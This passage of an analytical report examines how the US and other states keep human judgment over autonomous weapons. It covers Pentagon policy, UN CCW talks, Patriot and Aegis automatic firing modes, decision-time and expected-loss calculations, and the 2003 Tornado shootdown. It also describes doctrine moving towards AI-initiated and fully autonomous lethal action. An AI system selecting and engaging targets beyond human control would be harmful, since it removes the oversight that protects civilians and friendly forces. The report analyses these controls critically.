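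It is uncertain how closely programmes follow policies of this kind. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), by the broadcaster KJZZ, describes a survey published in October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. The survey covered ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI project. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's six tenets of responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The tenets come from a 2021 memo, and the audit's director, Alissa Czyz, pointed out that a memo is not a department instruction. Directive 3000.09 carries more weight and requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's wider responsible-AI strategy. In February, an office authorised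 to hire ten people to help manage education on the guidelines had only three working in it. The survey can't show how common the problem is, because it covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage and not all of them weapons, but it does suggest that a requirement can exist for years without reaching the people who build the systems.

### The overdue revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) called for the 2023 directive to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. The revised text was still not public at the end of September, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, which drew on reporting by The Washington Post. The 2023 version remains the latest public statement of the policy.

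The memorandum offers some clues about the direction of the revision. It calls for AI systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Commanders remain accountable for meeting legal and constitutional obligations, but the memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment".

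The memorandum covers every national-security use of AI, from procurement to intelligence, so that omission is only weak evidence of a change in weapons policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) says only that the memorandum could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. But judgment and controllability are different requirements. A commander who can monitor and recall a swarm of drones has control in the memorandum's sense, even if nobody thought carefully before sending it out. Conversely, a commander may decide carefully to launch a missile that nobody can then recall. If the new directive replaced one standard with the other, some weapons would be easier to approve and others harder.

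### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the US military approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how US forces decide what to attack. It did not announce the new edition, but Bloomberg reviewed the text in June. A new chapter on the future describes a move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and states that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require the force to adopt completely autonomous systems.

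Other passages, by contrast, say forces must avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix warns that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area, whatever tool they use. The revision also adds material on reducing civilian harm. It appeared weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed an estimated 120 children. Bloomberg could not establish whether the revision reflected lessons from the Iran war, and a Joint Staff spokesperson said the changes came from a process lasting several years.

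In reply to the article, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The official was describing present practice and the new chapter is about future systems, so the statement neither contradicts the chapter nor guarantees anything about those systems.

The more practical difficulty for anyone planning a strike is that the doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not provide them. Bloomberg noted that the revision of Directive 3000.09 might provide them. Until the revision appears, planners know the force's general direction but not what they should refuse to do. Outsiders can't check the doctrine's current wording because the latest public edition dates from 2018.

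Congress has been debating how to organise the military's autonomous systems. Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget line and authority over operational testing, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The proposed command resembles the Autonomous Warfare Command that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth has ordered the department to prepare by October 2027. Only the Senate version of the bill included the provision, and congressional support for the new command looked uncertain in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

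Such a command could change who applies the standard of human judgment, though not the standard itself. A command that both wants a weapon and tests it would probably find and fix faults faster, but it would also have a reason to pass the weapon. Under the current directive, the Pentagon's operational testing director approves the test plans for major programmes. That safeguard will matter more as the Army tries to field autonomous fires and combat vehicles by the 2028 fiscal year. Few offensive systems of this kind that select their own targets would fit the exemptions for defending ships, bases and vehicles.

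### France draws the line elsewhere

In its 2021 opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons, France's Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, distinguished fully autonomous weapons (LAWS) from partially autonomous ones (PALWS). It defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that can change its own rules of operation beyond the framework people set for it, and can act without any assessment of the situation by military command. The committee held that France should renounce such weapons. A partially autonomous weapon may identify, classify and even engage targets, but only under the control of military command and within the limits it has set.

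France and the United States define autonomy differently. The Phalanx counts as autonomous under the American Directive 3000.09. In French terms it is only partially autonomous, because it cannot rewrite its criteria and works within the mode, place and time that a commander has chosen. France can therefore reject "autonomous" weapons and the United States can accept them, even though both navies use such guns in much the same way.

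Critics could fairly object that, for current guns and missiles, the French committee has ruled out a weapon few commanders would want, since an officer gains little from a machine that may abandon its orders. The objection is weaker for systems that learn. A drone that updates how it recognises targets during a mission could drift outside the framework without anyone having decided that it should. On the French approach, the important question about such a drone is whether the limits still hold, whereas the American definition depends on who selects the target. Both questions are worth asking, because a drone could do well on one and badly on the other.

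The opinion also raises a tension within the chain of command. Headquarters can see the whole operation and may have the specialists who understand the software, which favours central supervision. But French forces, like many others, delegate decisions to the lowest level able to make them, because the officer on the spot knows things that headquarters does not and can keep working when communications fail. Requiring a distant staff to supervise every partially autonomous weapon would take some of that freedom from local commanders, and could leave the weapon useless when its link is jammed. Yet the framework protects much less if local commanders can widen the weapon's limits themselves. One compromise would be for headquarters to set outer limits that local commanders can tighten but not loosen. This works better for area and duration than for targets, since a local commander may find that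 the approved target list is out of date.

Britain's 2022 policy on AI in defence calls for "context-appropriate human involvement". Under the policy, this may mean that people supervise the weapon in real time or that they control it through limits set before it starts. Australia told the UN expert group in 2019 that it controls weapons through a system of measures, from legal review and design to training and rules of engagement. Its doctrine on AI in targeting is still to come, and an article in The Cove offers five draft procedures for units to adapt in the meantime. This is a reasonable stopgap, but procedures may take shape before the principles they are supposed to apply.

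### What governments agreed in Geneva

States have tried to write a common standard through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The treaty's group of governmental experts works by consensus, so any member can block a text. By December 2025, the group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This combines "judgment", the term the United States prefers, with "control", the term campaigners prefer, and "context-appropriate" allows both to vary with the circumstances.

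The chair of the talks had asked delegations what the phrase was meant to permit. One question, recorded in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, was whether people could sometimes exercise judgment and control indirectly, before the system selects and engages a target. By August 2026, the draft's paragraph on judgment and control included specific measures. The International Committee of the Red Cross valued these as practical operational guidance in a working paper for the session (ICRC, 2026). Another paragraph of the draft required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

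The experts adopted their final report on 4 September after three years of work, the chair told a later meeting recorded by the United Nations. The report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the negotiations dropped design and development, ethical considerations, and all four required properties from the text. The text's scope also narrowed from international law in general to the law of war. Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text.

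The draft had required a person to verify military targets identified by AI before an attack. Adevărul reported that American and Russian diplomats had this requirement removed during about fifteen hours of amendments on the last day. Taken literally, it would have been hard to reconcile with any fast defensive weapon whose program counts as AI, because no one can verify a missile in ten seconds with much confidence. But drafters could have exempted those weapons, as the American directive exempts them from its senior review. Deleting the whole provision meant that it no longer covered slow attacks either, in which a person would have had plenty of time to check the target.

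States disagree about what references to control and human judgment require. In a statement transcribed by the United Nations, Turkey said that these references create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not demand constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. The second point is hard to dispute, since few states want such control over missile defences. The first has larger consequences because, on Turkey's reading, a state that already believes it obeys the law of war does not have to change anything.

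By then, 76 states, including a majority of the convention's members, supported moving to negotiations. On 21 November, the review conference instead gave the experts a two-year mandate to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument. *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, in the newsletter Banner and Backbone, explains that the mandate avoids the word "negotiate" because some countries rejected it. The chair had proposed two years to negotiate a binding protocol. Washington, which had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding instrument, got the looser wording but not the slower timetable.

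The newsletter reports that the Guardian placed France among the countries that resisted a binding law, but that NPR placed it among at least fifty that wanted a strict timetable for one. Both accounts could be partly right if France supported a timetable but disliked particular obligations.

### Is "appropriate" too vague to guide anyone?

Campaigners for meaningful human control think the American standard of "appropriate" human judgment falls far short of it. The word "appropriate" is easy to criticise because it doesn't tell a weapon designer how much judgment a drone should leave to people when it searches fifty square kilometres for two hours. A standard that can fit every weapon can't rule any of them out, and it lets an official approve a doubtful system without stating what would have made it unacceptable.

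The United States argued in a 2018 government paper, cited in a Congressional Research Service primer (2026), that no single level of human judgment suits every case. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. The primer adds that human judgment over the use of force means broader involvement in how, when, where and why forces use the weapon, rather than manual control. This is a persuasive argument against requiring a person to approve every shot, which would make the Phalanx useless against a fast missile. The same rule could not suit both the Phalanx and an armed drone over a town, because one loose enough for the Phalanx would be reckless for the drone.

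But the reply deals with only one of the complaints. A standard can vary and still be definite, just as speed limits differ between roads but each road has a specific limit. Policy could list the factors that call for more human involvement, such as people among the targets, civilians nearby, a long search or no way to recall the weapon. It could also set a minimum level of human involvement for each class of weapon.

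A better argument for the flexible wording is that detailed limits can go out of date within a year. An enemy who reads them also learns what American weapons will not do, and officials may satisfy a checklist without thinking about the weapon in front of them. The first worry is weaker now that NSPM-11 calls for an annual review, because outdated limits need not stay in place for long. The worry about an enemy justifies classifying some details, but they should still be written down.

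The directive doesn't specify what "appropriate" means, but elsewhere it is more specific than its critics sometimes allow. Its exemptions from senior review show which autonomous weapons the department finds least troubling: those that an operator supervises, that defend something, and that aim at equipment. A lethal autonomous weapon that lacks any of these features must go before the senior officials. The exemptions therefore provide a rough scale of concern, although they determine only who must review a weapon and not what the reviewers should conclude.

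Replacing "appropriate" with "meaningful" or "context-appropriate" would not help much, because neither is more precise. The American standard and its main rival differ over whether people must be involved in particular attacks or may make their judgments beforehand, and no adjective can settle that. Leaders run into the same difficulty when they avoid the technical vocabulary. According to the US Treasury secretary, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on 19 November 2026 that no major military operation may go ahead on an AI's decision alone. Neither government has said whether it would be enough for a person to approve the whole operation or whether a commander must confirm each strike, a question raised in the Czech site Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

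Courts clarify equally vague words, such as "reasonable", by deciding cases and publishing their reasons. The senior review could clarify "appropriate" in a similar way, since the officials have to apply the word to real weapons. But the directive does not require them to publish their reasons or share them with the commanders who will use the weapon. A ship's captain may know that three officials in Washington found the level of judgment appropriate but not know which facts persuaded them, and so not know when those facts no longer hold.

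## Who may authorise an automatic mode, and on what grounds

After officials have approved a weapon, a commander still has to decide when and where it may fire without waiting for a person's command. Two American air-defence systems, Patriot and Aegis, give commanders that choice. Patriot is the Army's truck-mounted missile system. Aegis combines radar, computers and missiles on Navy cruisers and destroyers.

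### How Patriot divides the work

A Patriot crew chooses two settings. The identification setting determines whether an operator or the computer labels each radar track as friendly, unknown or hostile. Either way, the label depends on the track's position and speed, its electronic emissions, and its reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded signal that friendly aircraft should answer. The engagement setting determines whether an operator or the computer fires. In semi-automatic mode, the computer ranks the threatening targets and waits for an operator to engage them. In automatic mode, it fires at any threat that meets set parameters unless an operator stops it.

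*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the two systems and shows that Aegis has close equivalents.

| Division of work | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| A person identifies each track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| The computer identifies tracks | Automatic identification | Identification doctrine statement |
| The computer picks out threats and a person fires | Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM doctrine statement |
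| The computer fires unless a person stops it | Automatic engagement | Auto-Special doctrine statement |

Patriot's settings for identification and engagement interact. If a crew combines manual identification with automatic engagement, labelling a track hostile may be enough to make the computer fire, so an operator who seems only to be classifying the track is in effect deciding to shoot. With automatic identification and semi-automatic engagement, the operator presses the button but relies on the computer's label to justify doing so. In some of the Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003, a person approved engaging a wrongly identified track.

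In a Patriot battery, the tactical control officer identifies tracks and decides whether to engage, while an assistant helps with track information and fires the missile (Bertuccelli, *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, MIT student project, 2004). In the battalion control centre above the battery, a tactical director and another assistant work the consoles (Army manual *FM 44-100-2*). Public accounts are less clear about who may order a change of mode. The Army writes its rules of engagement and airspace orders for each theatre, so permission for automatic mode probably comes from above the battery, with the officer at the console making the change.

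The operator can override any automatic engagement decision, according to the Army's 1997 manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*. But overriding one engagement leaves the battery in automatic mode, and the computer may fire at the next track that meets the parameters. An override is enough if one odd track caused the problem, but if the parameters are wrong for the local air traffic, the crew has to change the parameters or return to semi-automatic mode.

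### Doctrine statements on Aegis ships

Aegis crews automate their work by entering doctrine statements into the ship's combat system. Each statement specifies which tracks it covers and what the computer should do. In an invented example, a statement might instruct the computer to fire at every track that is within 15 miles of the ship, lower than 100 metres, closing at more than 250 metres a second and giving no friendly reply.

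Only an Auto-Special statement lets the system launch by itself. An IFF statement makes the system query every track in a certain area. An identification statement labels tracks by position, speed, course and IFF reply. A drop-track statement removes tracks from the display that look false, such as those caused by weather clutter. Crews can activate these three singly or together without letting the computer fire. An Auto SM statement, named after the Navy's Standard Missile, alerts the crew to threats and leaves the crew to engage them.

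The drop-track statement affects human judgment in a way the others don't, even though it seems the most harmless of these. If it wrongly removes a track, the operator has nothing on the screen to question, as they would with a wrong label.

Doctrine statements let a commander decide what to delegate in much more detail than a single automatic setting does. A Navy specification for technical manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, describes people entering doctrine by hand to adjust and select the system's automatic reactions to threats and to the tactical surroundings. The commander can therefore allow automatic fire against low, fast tracks from one direction and require a person's decision for everything else. But several statements may be active at once, so whoever authorises a new one has to know how it will interact with the rest.

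On an Aegis cruiser, the captain or the tactical action officer, who leads the watch team, makes the main decisions. A combat systems coordinator then enters the statements and switches them on and off. If the cruiser runs air defence for a whole carrier group, a force tactical action officer controls that defence and is responsible for weapons releases, according to *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense* (Calfee and Rowe, 2004). The coordinator who enters an Auto-Special statement is therefore not responsible for the decision to use it.

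Crews can withdraw the permission by deactivating the statement, and they can halt a single engagement. They can also physically prevent the ship from firing, regardless of the software settings. A Navy training slide, *Weapon Posture 1*, describes a similar separation for warships in general. In that posture, the crew has installed the mechanical or electrical firing devices, and the fire-control system may be tracking and engaging automatically "at command discretion". According to the slide's notes, however, the ship still can't shoot until an operator takes further steps. A crew can therefore run the automatic logic and watch which tracks it would engage while keeping the weapons from firing.

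### The Army and the Navy chose different defaults

The default mode matters because crews tend to stay in it unless somebody gives an order. If the default is semi-automatic, somebody has to decide that the danger justifies automatic fire, whereas an automatic default stays on until somebody notices a reason to turn it off.

The Army has changed its policy on Patriot's automatic mode more than once. In Armed Forces Journal's *Controlling armed robots* (2011), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 30 years, recalls that around 1985 official policy was not to use the mode at all. That lasted until the 1991 Gulf War, when crews had to engage ballistic missiles. By 2002 an Army manual made automatic mode the default. The reason given for ballistic missiles was that operators had very little time to decide. Hawley writes that the Army went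 on believing the mode was safe against such missiles even though tests had shown that Patriot did not always classify tracks accurately. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army slowly moved away from that position.

The Navy has favoured human decisions from the start, according to Kahn and colleagues. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the IFF equipment might be faulty and recommended having as many aircraft as possible look at a contact that gave no reply. The two services had very similar technology, so the difference came from their choices about doctrine, staffing and training.

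This comparison doesn't show which default is safer, because Patriot batteries and Aegis ships face different traffic and threats, and both have fired at aircraft by mistake. Hawley adds that an army shocked by such accidents may impose rules of engagement so strict that they effectively remove the weapon from combat. A default can therefore be too cautious as well as too permissive, and a force that never reviews its default may discover the problem only after a disaster.

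### Three permissions that people confuse

A statement that officials have "authorised" a weapon can refer to any of three permissions.

Approval to field a weapon allows forces to have it for real operations. Department officials grant this approval after tests and legal and safety reviews, with an additional senior review for some autonomous weapons. Authority to use the weapon in an operation allows a particular commander to use it against certain targets, in a certain place, under certain rules. A mode order switches the weapon into or out of automatic mode, usually for a limited time.

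Suppose an air base receives a radar-guided gun for shooting down drones. The Department of War has approved the gun for fielding, but the base commander may not yet have authority to fire at drones over the neighbouring farmland. Even with that authority, the commander may keep the gun in semi-automatic mode on most days because light aircraft use the same airspace. One night, after an attack warning, the duty officer may receive permission to switch to automatic between two and four in the morning. Using automatic fire lawfully and within policy requires all three permissions, and none implies the next.

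The rules on drones over American bases are an example of operational authority. Guidance that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed in December 2025 lets the heads of the services designate which facilities and assets to protect, ExecutiveGov reported. It also removed a limit that had tied defensive action to the base boundary, so commanders can act across a wider area. The Department of War's *JIATF-401 Announces Updated Guidance to Counter Drone Threats in the Homeland* presented this as giving base commanders the power to take decisive action. The guidance widens what a commander may do with an approved defence, but it doesn't approve any new weapon for fielding or determine whether a gun should be in automatic mode at a particular time.

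The three permissions also differ in how quickly people can withdraw them. An operator can leave automatic mode in moments. Changing the authority to use a weapon takes a new order, which has to reach every unit concerned. Withdrawing a fielding approval may take weeks, and by then the weapon may be in service in many places. If officials field a weapon despite doubts, expecting commanders to be careful, they are relying on the mode order to make up for weaknesses in the approval. This can work if someone tells the commanders about the doubts.

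### How much time is left for a person

The usual reason for choosing automatic mode is that a person would be too slow. Whether that is true depends on how fast the target is and how far away the radar first detects it. The following illustration uses assumed times for everything except the missile's flight.

A ship's radar detects a missile 24 km away, roughly where a very low missile would come over the horizon. The missile arrives in 80 seconds at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, or in about 27 seconds at 900. Before then, the crew or the computer has to establish a reliable track, identify the target, and launch an interceptor early enough to reach it.

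| Step (illustration) | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Detection to arrival | 80 s | 27 s |
| Tracking (assumed) | −5 s | −5 s |
| Identification (assumed) | −10 s | −10 s |
| Interceptor launch and flight (assumed) | −10 s | −10 s |
| Left for a person to decide | 55 s | about 2 s |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts the time left to decide from 55 seconds to less than two, because the other steps still take 25 seconds. Even that is an overestimate, because it assumes that intercepting the missile right next to the ship would be good enough.

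Someone who needs ten seconds to decide would have enough time against any missile slower than about 686 metres a second (24,000 metres divided by 35 seconds). Earlier detection would also give them more time. If an aircraft or another ship detected the fast missile at 36 km, the missile would take 40 seconds to arrive, leaving 15 for a decision. A commander who dislikes automatic mode can therefore sometimes avoid it by moving a radar forward.

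How much these numbers matter depends on how long officers take to decide. Calfee and Rowe interviewed five experienced air-defence specialists to build a computer simulation of a cruiser's watch team, and many of them wanted it to distinguish officers by how quickly they decide. The simulated officers take up to 10 seconds if they are aggressive, 20 if they are balanced and 30 if they are cautious, with every time up to the maximum equally likely. All three would be in time for the slow missile, but the aggressive officer would be too late for the fast one in about 83% of cases, and the cautious officer in about 94%. The times are experts' estimates, not measurements, but they show that even very quick officers would rarely save the ship from the fast missile in semi-automatic mode.

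Automatic mode saves only the time a person would have taken. If tracking, identification and interception take longer than the missile's flight, an automatic response will also be too late. Bertuccelli gives rough times for a Patriot engagement: 20 seconds to detect a launch, 10 to 60 to identify the target, and 20 to select a launcher and load data into the missile. These add up to at least 50 seconds, almost twice the flight time of the fast missile in the illustration. A crew working at that pace would need faster equipment or earlier warning to gain anything from automatic fire.

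Ballistic missiles fired from farther away give more warning. Bertuccelli puts the flight of Iraq's Al Samoud missile at three to four minutes and that of the longer-range Al Hussein at six to seven. The battery can't use all of that time, because its interceptors can reach a missile only in the last part of its flight. But a commander who hears of a launch could use those minutes to order automatic mode, and cancel the order when the attack is over. The commander may therefore have time to deliberate about the mode, even if decisions about a particular track have to be made quickly.

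### Weighing a late decision against a wrong shot

Lack of time is a reason for automatic mode only if a late decision would do more harm than the mistakes a person would have prevented. A simple comparison makes the trade-off explicit. Let *p* be the chance, during one watch, that an attack succeeds because a human decision comes too late, and *L*₁ the loss if that happens. Let *q* be the chance, during the same watch, of a wrong shot that a person would have stopped, and *L*₂ the loss from that shot. Automatic mode is the better choice when

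*p* × *L*₁ > *q* × *L*₂.

Suppose that a successful attack would kill 20 people, a wrong shot would kill an aircraft's crew of two, and *q* is 0.002. The expected loss from wrong shots is then 0.004 lives per watch. If *p* is 0.001, the expected loss from late decisions in semi-automatic mode is 0.02 lives per watch, five times as much, so automatic mode is better. If *p* is 0.0001, the loss from late decisions falls to 0.002 lives, and semi-automatic mode is better. The expected losses are equal when *p* is 0.0002, or one watch in 5,000.

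These figures are invented, and a real commander must estimate every term. The term *p* combines the chance of an attack with the chance that a person would be too late to stop it. Against the fast missile in the earlier illustration, the aggressive officer is late 83% of the time, so automatic mode is the better choice if the chance of such an attack is more than about 1 in 4,200 per watch. Against the slow missile, no officer in the simulation would be late, so *p* is zero and automatic mode has no benefit, however likely the attack. A commander therefore has to know which missiles the enemy has, as well as whether the enemy is about to attack.

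*q* is probably harder to estimate. It depends on how much harmless traffic is nearby, how often the computer would mistake it for a threat, and how often a person would notice the mistake. Tests can help estimate the computer's error rate if conditions on the test range resembled those in the real sky. The commander has to judge how often the crew would notice. An inattentive crew would stop few wrong shots, so *q* would be small and the comparison would favour automatic mode. But automatic mode would then compare well only because the crew is inattentive, so the commander should also consider better training or a fresh crew.

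The losses are no easier to estimate. If the aircraft most likely to stray into the area is an airliner with 200 people aboard, *L*₂ is 200 instead of 2. Automatic mode is then the better choice only if *p* is above 0.02, a hundred times the earlier threshold. *L*₂ may also include harm that is hard to count, such as allied pilots refusing to fly near the battery. *L*₁ depends on whether another weapon could still stop the missile.

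Bertuccelli asked why Patriot crews kept using automatic mode even though their displays sometimes showed false targets. One possible explanation was that failing to launch at a real missile in time might kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If the losses are 1,000 and 10 lives, automatic mode has the lower expected loss unless wrong shots are more than a hundred times as likely as late decisions. Crews who reason this way may be rational and still occasionally shoot down friendly aircraft.

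That argument assumes that the interceptor works. If it destroys its target with probability *r*, automatic mode prevents only *r* × *p* × *L*₁. Calfee and Rowe's simulation gives each missile a 70% chance of a hit. Bertuccelli cites a sceptical estimate by the MIT physicist Theodore Postol that Patriot's interception rate might be zero. If that were right, automatic mode would have offered no benefit to offset wrong shots, and the great difference in losses would not have mattered.

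The comparison can also mislead a commander who sees only two options. In the earlier case where *p* is 0.0001, automatic mode is the worse choice. But suppose the commander limits automatic fire to low, fast tracks coming from the sea, and this excludes 90% of the wrong shots but only 10% of the attacks. The benefit falls from 0.002 to 0.0018 lives per watch, while the expected loss from wrong shots falls from 0.004 to 0.0004, so automatic mode becomes clearly the better choice. Choosing a narrower set of targets may matter more than choosing between the modes, and doctrine statements make this kind of choice possible.

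The arithmetic is unlikely to settle a close case. An intelligence officer may be unable to say whether *p* is nearer to 0.001 or 0.0001, and the two values give opposite answers. The comparison is still useful for finding which estimate the decision depends on and for recording the commander's reasons. The law of war applies whatever the result. Automatic fire that would not distinguish civilian from military aircraft is unlawful even if a calculation shows that it would save lives on average.

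### Deveraux's four pillars

American policy gives much more guidance on how to approve an autonomous weapon than on how a commander should authorise its use. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a monograph from the US Army War College, tries to fill that gap. It observes that the Pentagon's short directive uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times but doesn't tell a commander what to do before launching an autonomous weapon. The monograph proposes a framework with four pillars: certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

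Certification means that the people who plan for or use these weapons hold a formal qualification. Policy would also specify which commanders have the authority to release a weapon and what they must do first. Deveraux argues that when a staff trained and certified on the weapon has planned a lawful engagement, the planning meets the standard of appropriate human judgment. The proposal follows a principle from Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. Under that principle, it is enough that a person deliberately chose to make a lawful attack and that the weapon's use followed directly from that choice.

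Deveraux would impose few general restrictions, because a rule that allowed attacks only on unmistakable targets, such as air-defence systems and tracked vehicles, would make the weapons much less useful. The department might still forbid attacks on people, or on wheeled vehicles that look like civilian ones. Most limits would come from a planning checklist for each mission, covering flight paths, engagement areas, how long the weapon may operate without human contact, and which targets it may attack in each phase. Staffs would also have to explain why the situation calls for an autonomous weapon, for example because the enemy is jamming communications or the unit has no air support.

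Accountability means that a commander remains responsible when a weapon hits something unintended. Deveraux recommends fixed procedures for reporting and investigating such engagements, and perhaps a database like the one the department uses for aviation mishaps. Designers, trainers and other units could then learn from accidents that might otherwise be recorded only by the unit involved.

Deveraux mostly considers offensive weapons, and treats rapid missile defence as teamwork between people and machines, separate from the use of autonomous weapons. But Deveraux's pillars apply reasonably well to an order setting a weapon's mode, because a Patriot commander also needs a trained crew, permission to use automatic mode, limits on targets and time, and a way to report a wrong shot.

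### How high to hold the authority

Deveraux warns that letting only the secretary of war or a combatant commander release an autonomous weapon, though it might seem the most cautious policy, would turn a tactical tool into a strategic weapon that units would rarely get to use. Release authority should vary with the theatre and the weapon, as it does for long-range missiles and for mines that artillery or aircraft scatter. A joint task force or a division might control the most controversial weapons, those that operate deep in enemy territory, while brigades or even battalions might control less controversial ones.

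The case against requiring senior approval is strongest when time is short. If it takes ten minutes to get an answer from a senior headquarters on switching a Patriot battery to automatic, an Al Samoud missile will have landed by then. Senior officers also have little attention to spare for each request and may begin to approve them all.

On the other hand, a senior headquarters has better intelligence about the chance of an attack and a clearer idea of the diplomatic harm if the battery shoots down an ally's aircraft, so it is often better placed to estimate *p* and *L*₂ from the earlier comparison. The battalion knows more about the traffic it has seen that morning and how tired its crew is, so it is better placed to estimate *q*.

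One practical answer is for headquarters to delegate the authority in advance, under set conditions. For example, it could permit automatic mode against ballistic missiles for two hours after any launch warning, as long as no friendly aircraft are due in the area. The battalion could act at once under those conditions and would otherwise have to ask headquarters. This takes more work than keeping the authority at headquarters or giving it to the battalion outright, because someone has to write the conditions and keep them up to date.

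A more fundamental objection is that if Deveraux counts planning by a certified staff as sufficient judgment, a force could meet the standard before anyone knows what the weapon will find. Deveraux also proposes to redefine the "loop" as all the considerations about a weapon's design and use. Under that definition, every weapon would be under human control, even a missile that a careless staff launched towards a crowded town, so the standard couldn't rule out any weapon.

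Deveraux has a partial reply, because a staff can fail the pillars by lacking certification, ignoring the checklist or planning an unlawful attack. The framework can therefore separate good authorisations from bad ones, even though its definition of control can't. Planning also seems to be enough in some cases. The staff of a ship far from any air route can judge in advance that fast, low, closing tracks will be missiles, and a further human decision about each one would do little except delay the response.

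But the reply works only while the facts behind the plan remain true, and local traffic can change within hours. Deveraux's limit on how long a weapon may operate without human contact would help if planners set it according to how fast the situation could change. A better rule would require planners to list the facts the plan relies on and name who will cancel the authorisation if one of them stops being true. Without such a rule, a force could treat the planning as sufficient judgment just because the right people had done it.

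### Counting delay as a risk

*Accelerating Employment of Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems to Protect American Airspace Sovereignty*, a memorandum that Hegseth signed on 28 September and the department released in October 2026, requires officials who approve counter-drone defences to treat delay as an operational risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reported that the memorandum was aimed at bottlenecks such as slow safety reviews and long waits for radio frequencies.

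The memorandum puts pressure on officials who delay or refuse approval. Anyone who rejects a request must send a signed explanation to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the department's work against drones. Every obstacle to approval must have a named owner, a deadline and a way to refer it to more senior officials. If an official doesn't act on a request within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office. When tests show a low or manageable risk, officials are to give interim, conditional or temporary approvals while the longer paperwork continues. A corrected version, dated 5 November, mainly changed which lawyers handle completed legal reviews. According to Vincent, the corrected version has officials record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

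It is reasonable in principle to weigh the dangers of delay as well as those of the weapon, because a base that waits six months for a defence against drones is exposed to them throughout. Officials may have had a reason to be too slow, since people tend to blame them more readily for an accident than for an attack that a faster approval might have prevented. Still, the value of a review depends on what it finds. Two more weeks of testing are worth the delay if they reveal that a gun mistakes light aircraft for drones, but not if they only repeat an earlier test.

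The new rules may also push officials too far towards approval. The department's announcement, which the St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, requires a written rationale for a denial but mentions none for an approval. Busy officials may find it easier to approve a doubtful request than to justify refusing it. Requiring a short explanation for both would correct this with little delay, and would let later commanders see why a request was approved.

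The memorandum mostly concerns permission to field these defences, despite the word "employment" in its title. It leaves the existing rules on operational use unchanged, including those for action under section 130i of title 10 of the US Code, which allows the department to protect certain facilities from drones. It therefore gives commanders no new authority to fire at drones and doesn't permit crews to switch guns to automatic. It also doesn't authorise anyone to break the law or compromise the safety of the public or service members.

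It may still affect the choice of mode indirectly. According to ExecutiveGov, one of its principles is that delivering equipment counts as success only once operators have the people, training, policies and permissions to use it lawfully and safely. That principle should discourage units from switching on a weapon they barely know. But faster and interim approvals also mean that some weapons will arrive with a shorter test record, so their commanders will have less evidence for estimating *q*. Such a commander could keep the weapon in semi-automatic mode at first, record which tracks it would have fired at, and allow automatic fire once the record is good enough.

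## What combat does to judgment, shown by mistaken engagements

A commander who keeps a weapon in semi-automatic mode relies on the crew to catch the computer's mistakes. Inquiries into mistaken engagements show that combat can make this difficult. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and, less than two weeks later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in total. Between the two incidents, the Army changed how crews operated Patriot to give people firmer control over firing.

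### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft had just begun its descent and was at about 17,900 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry.

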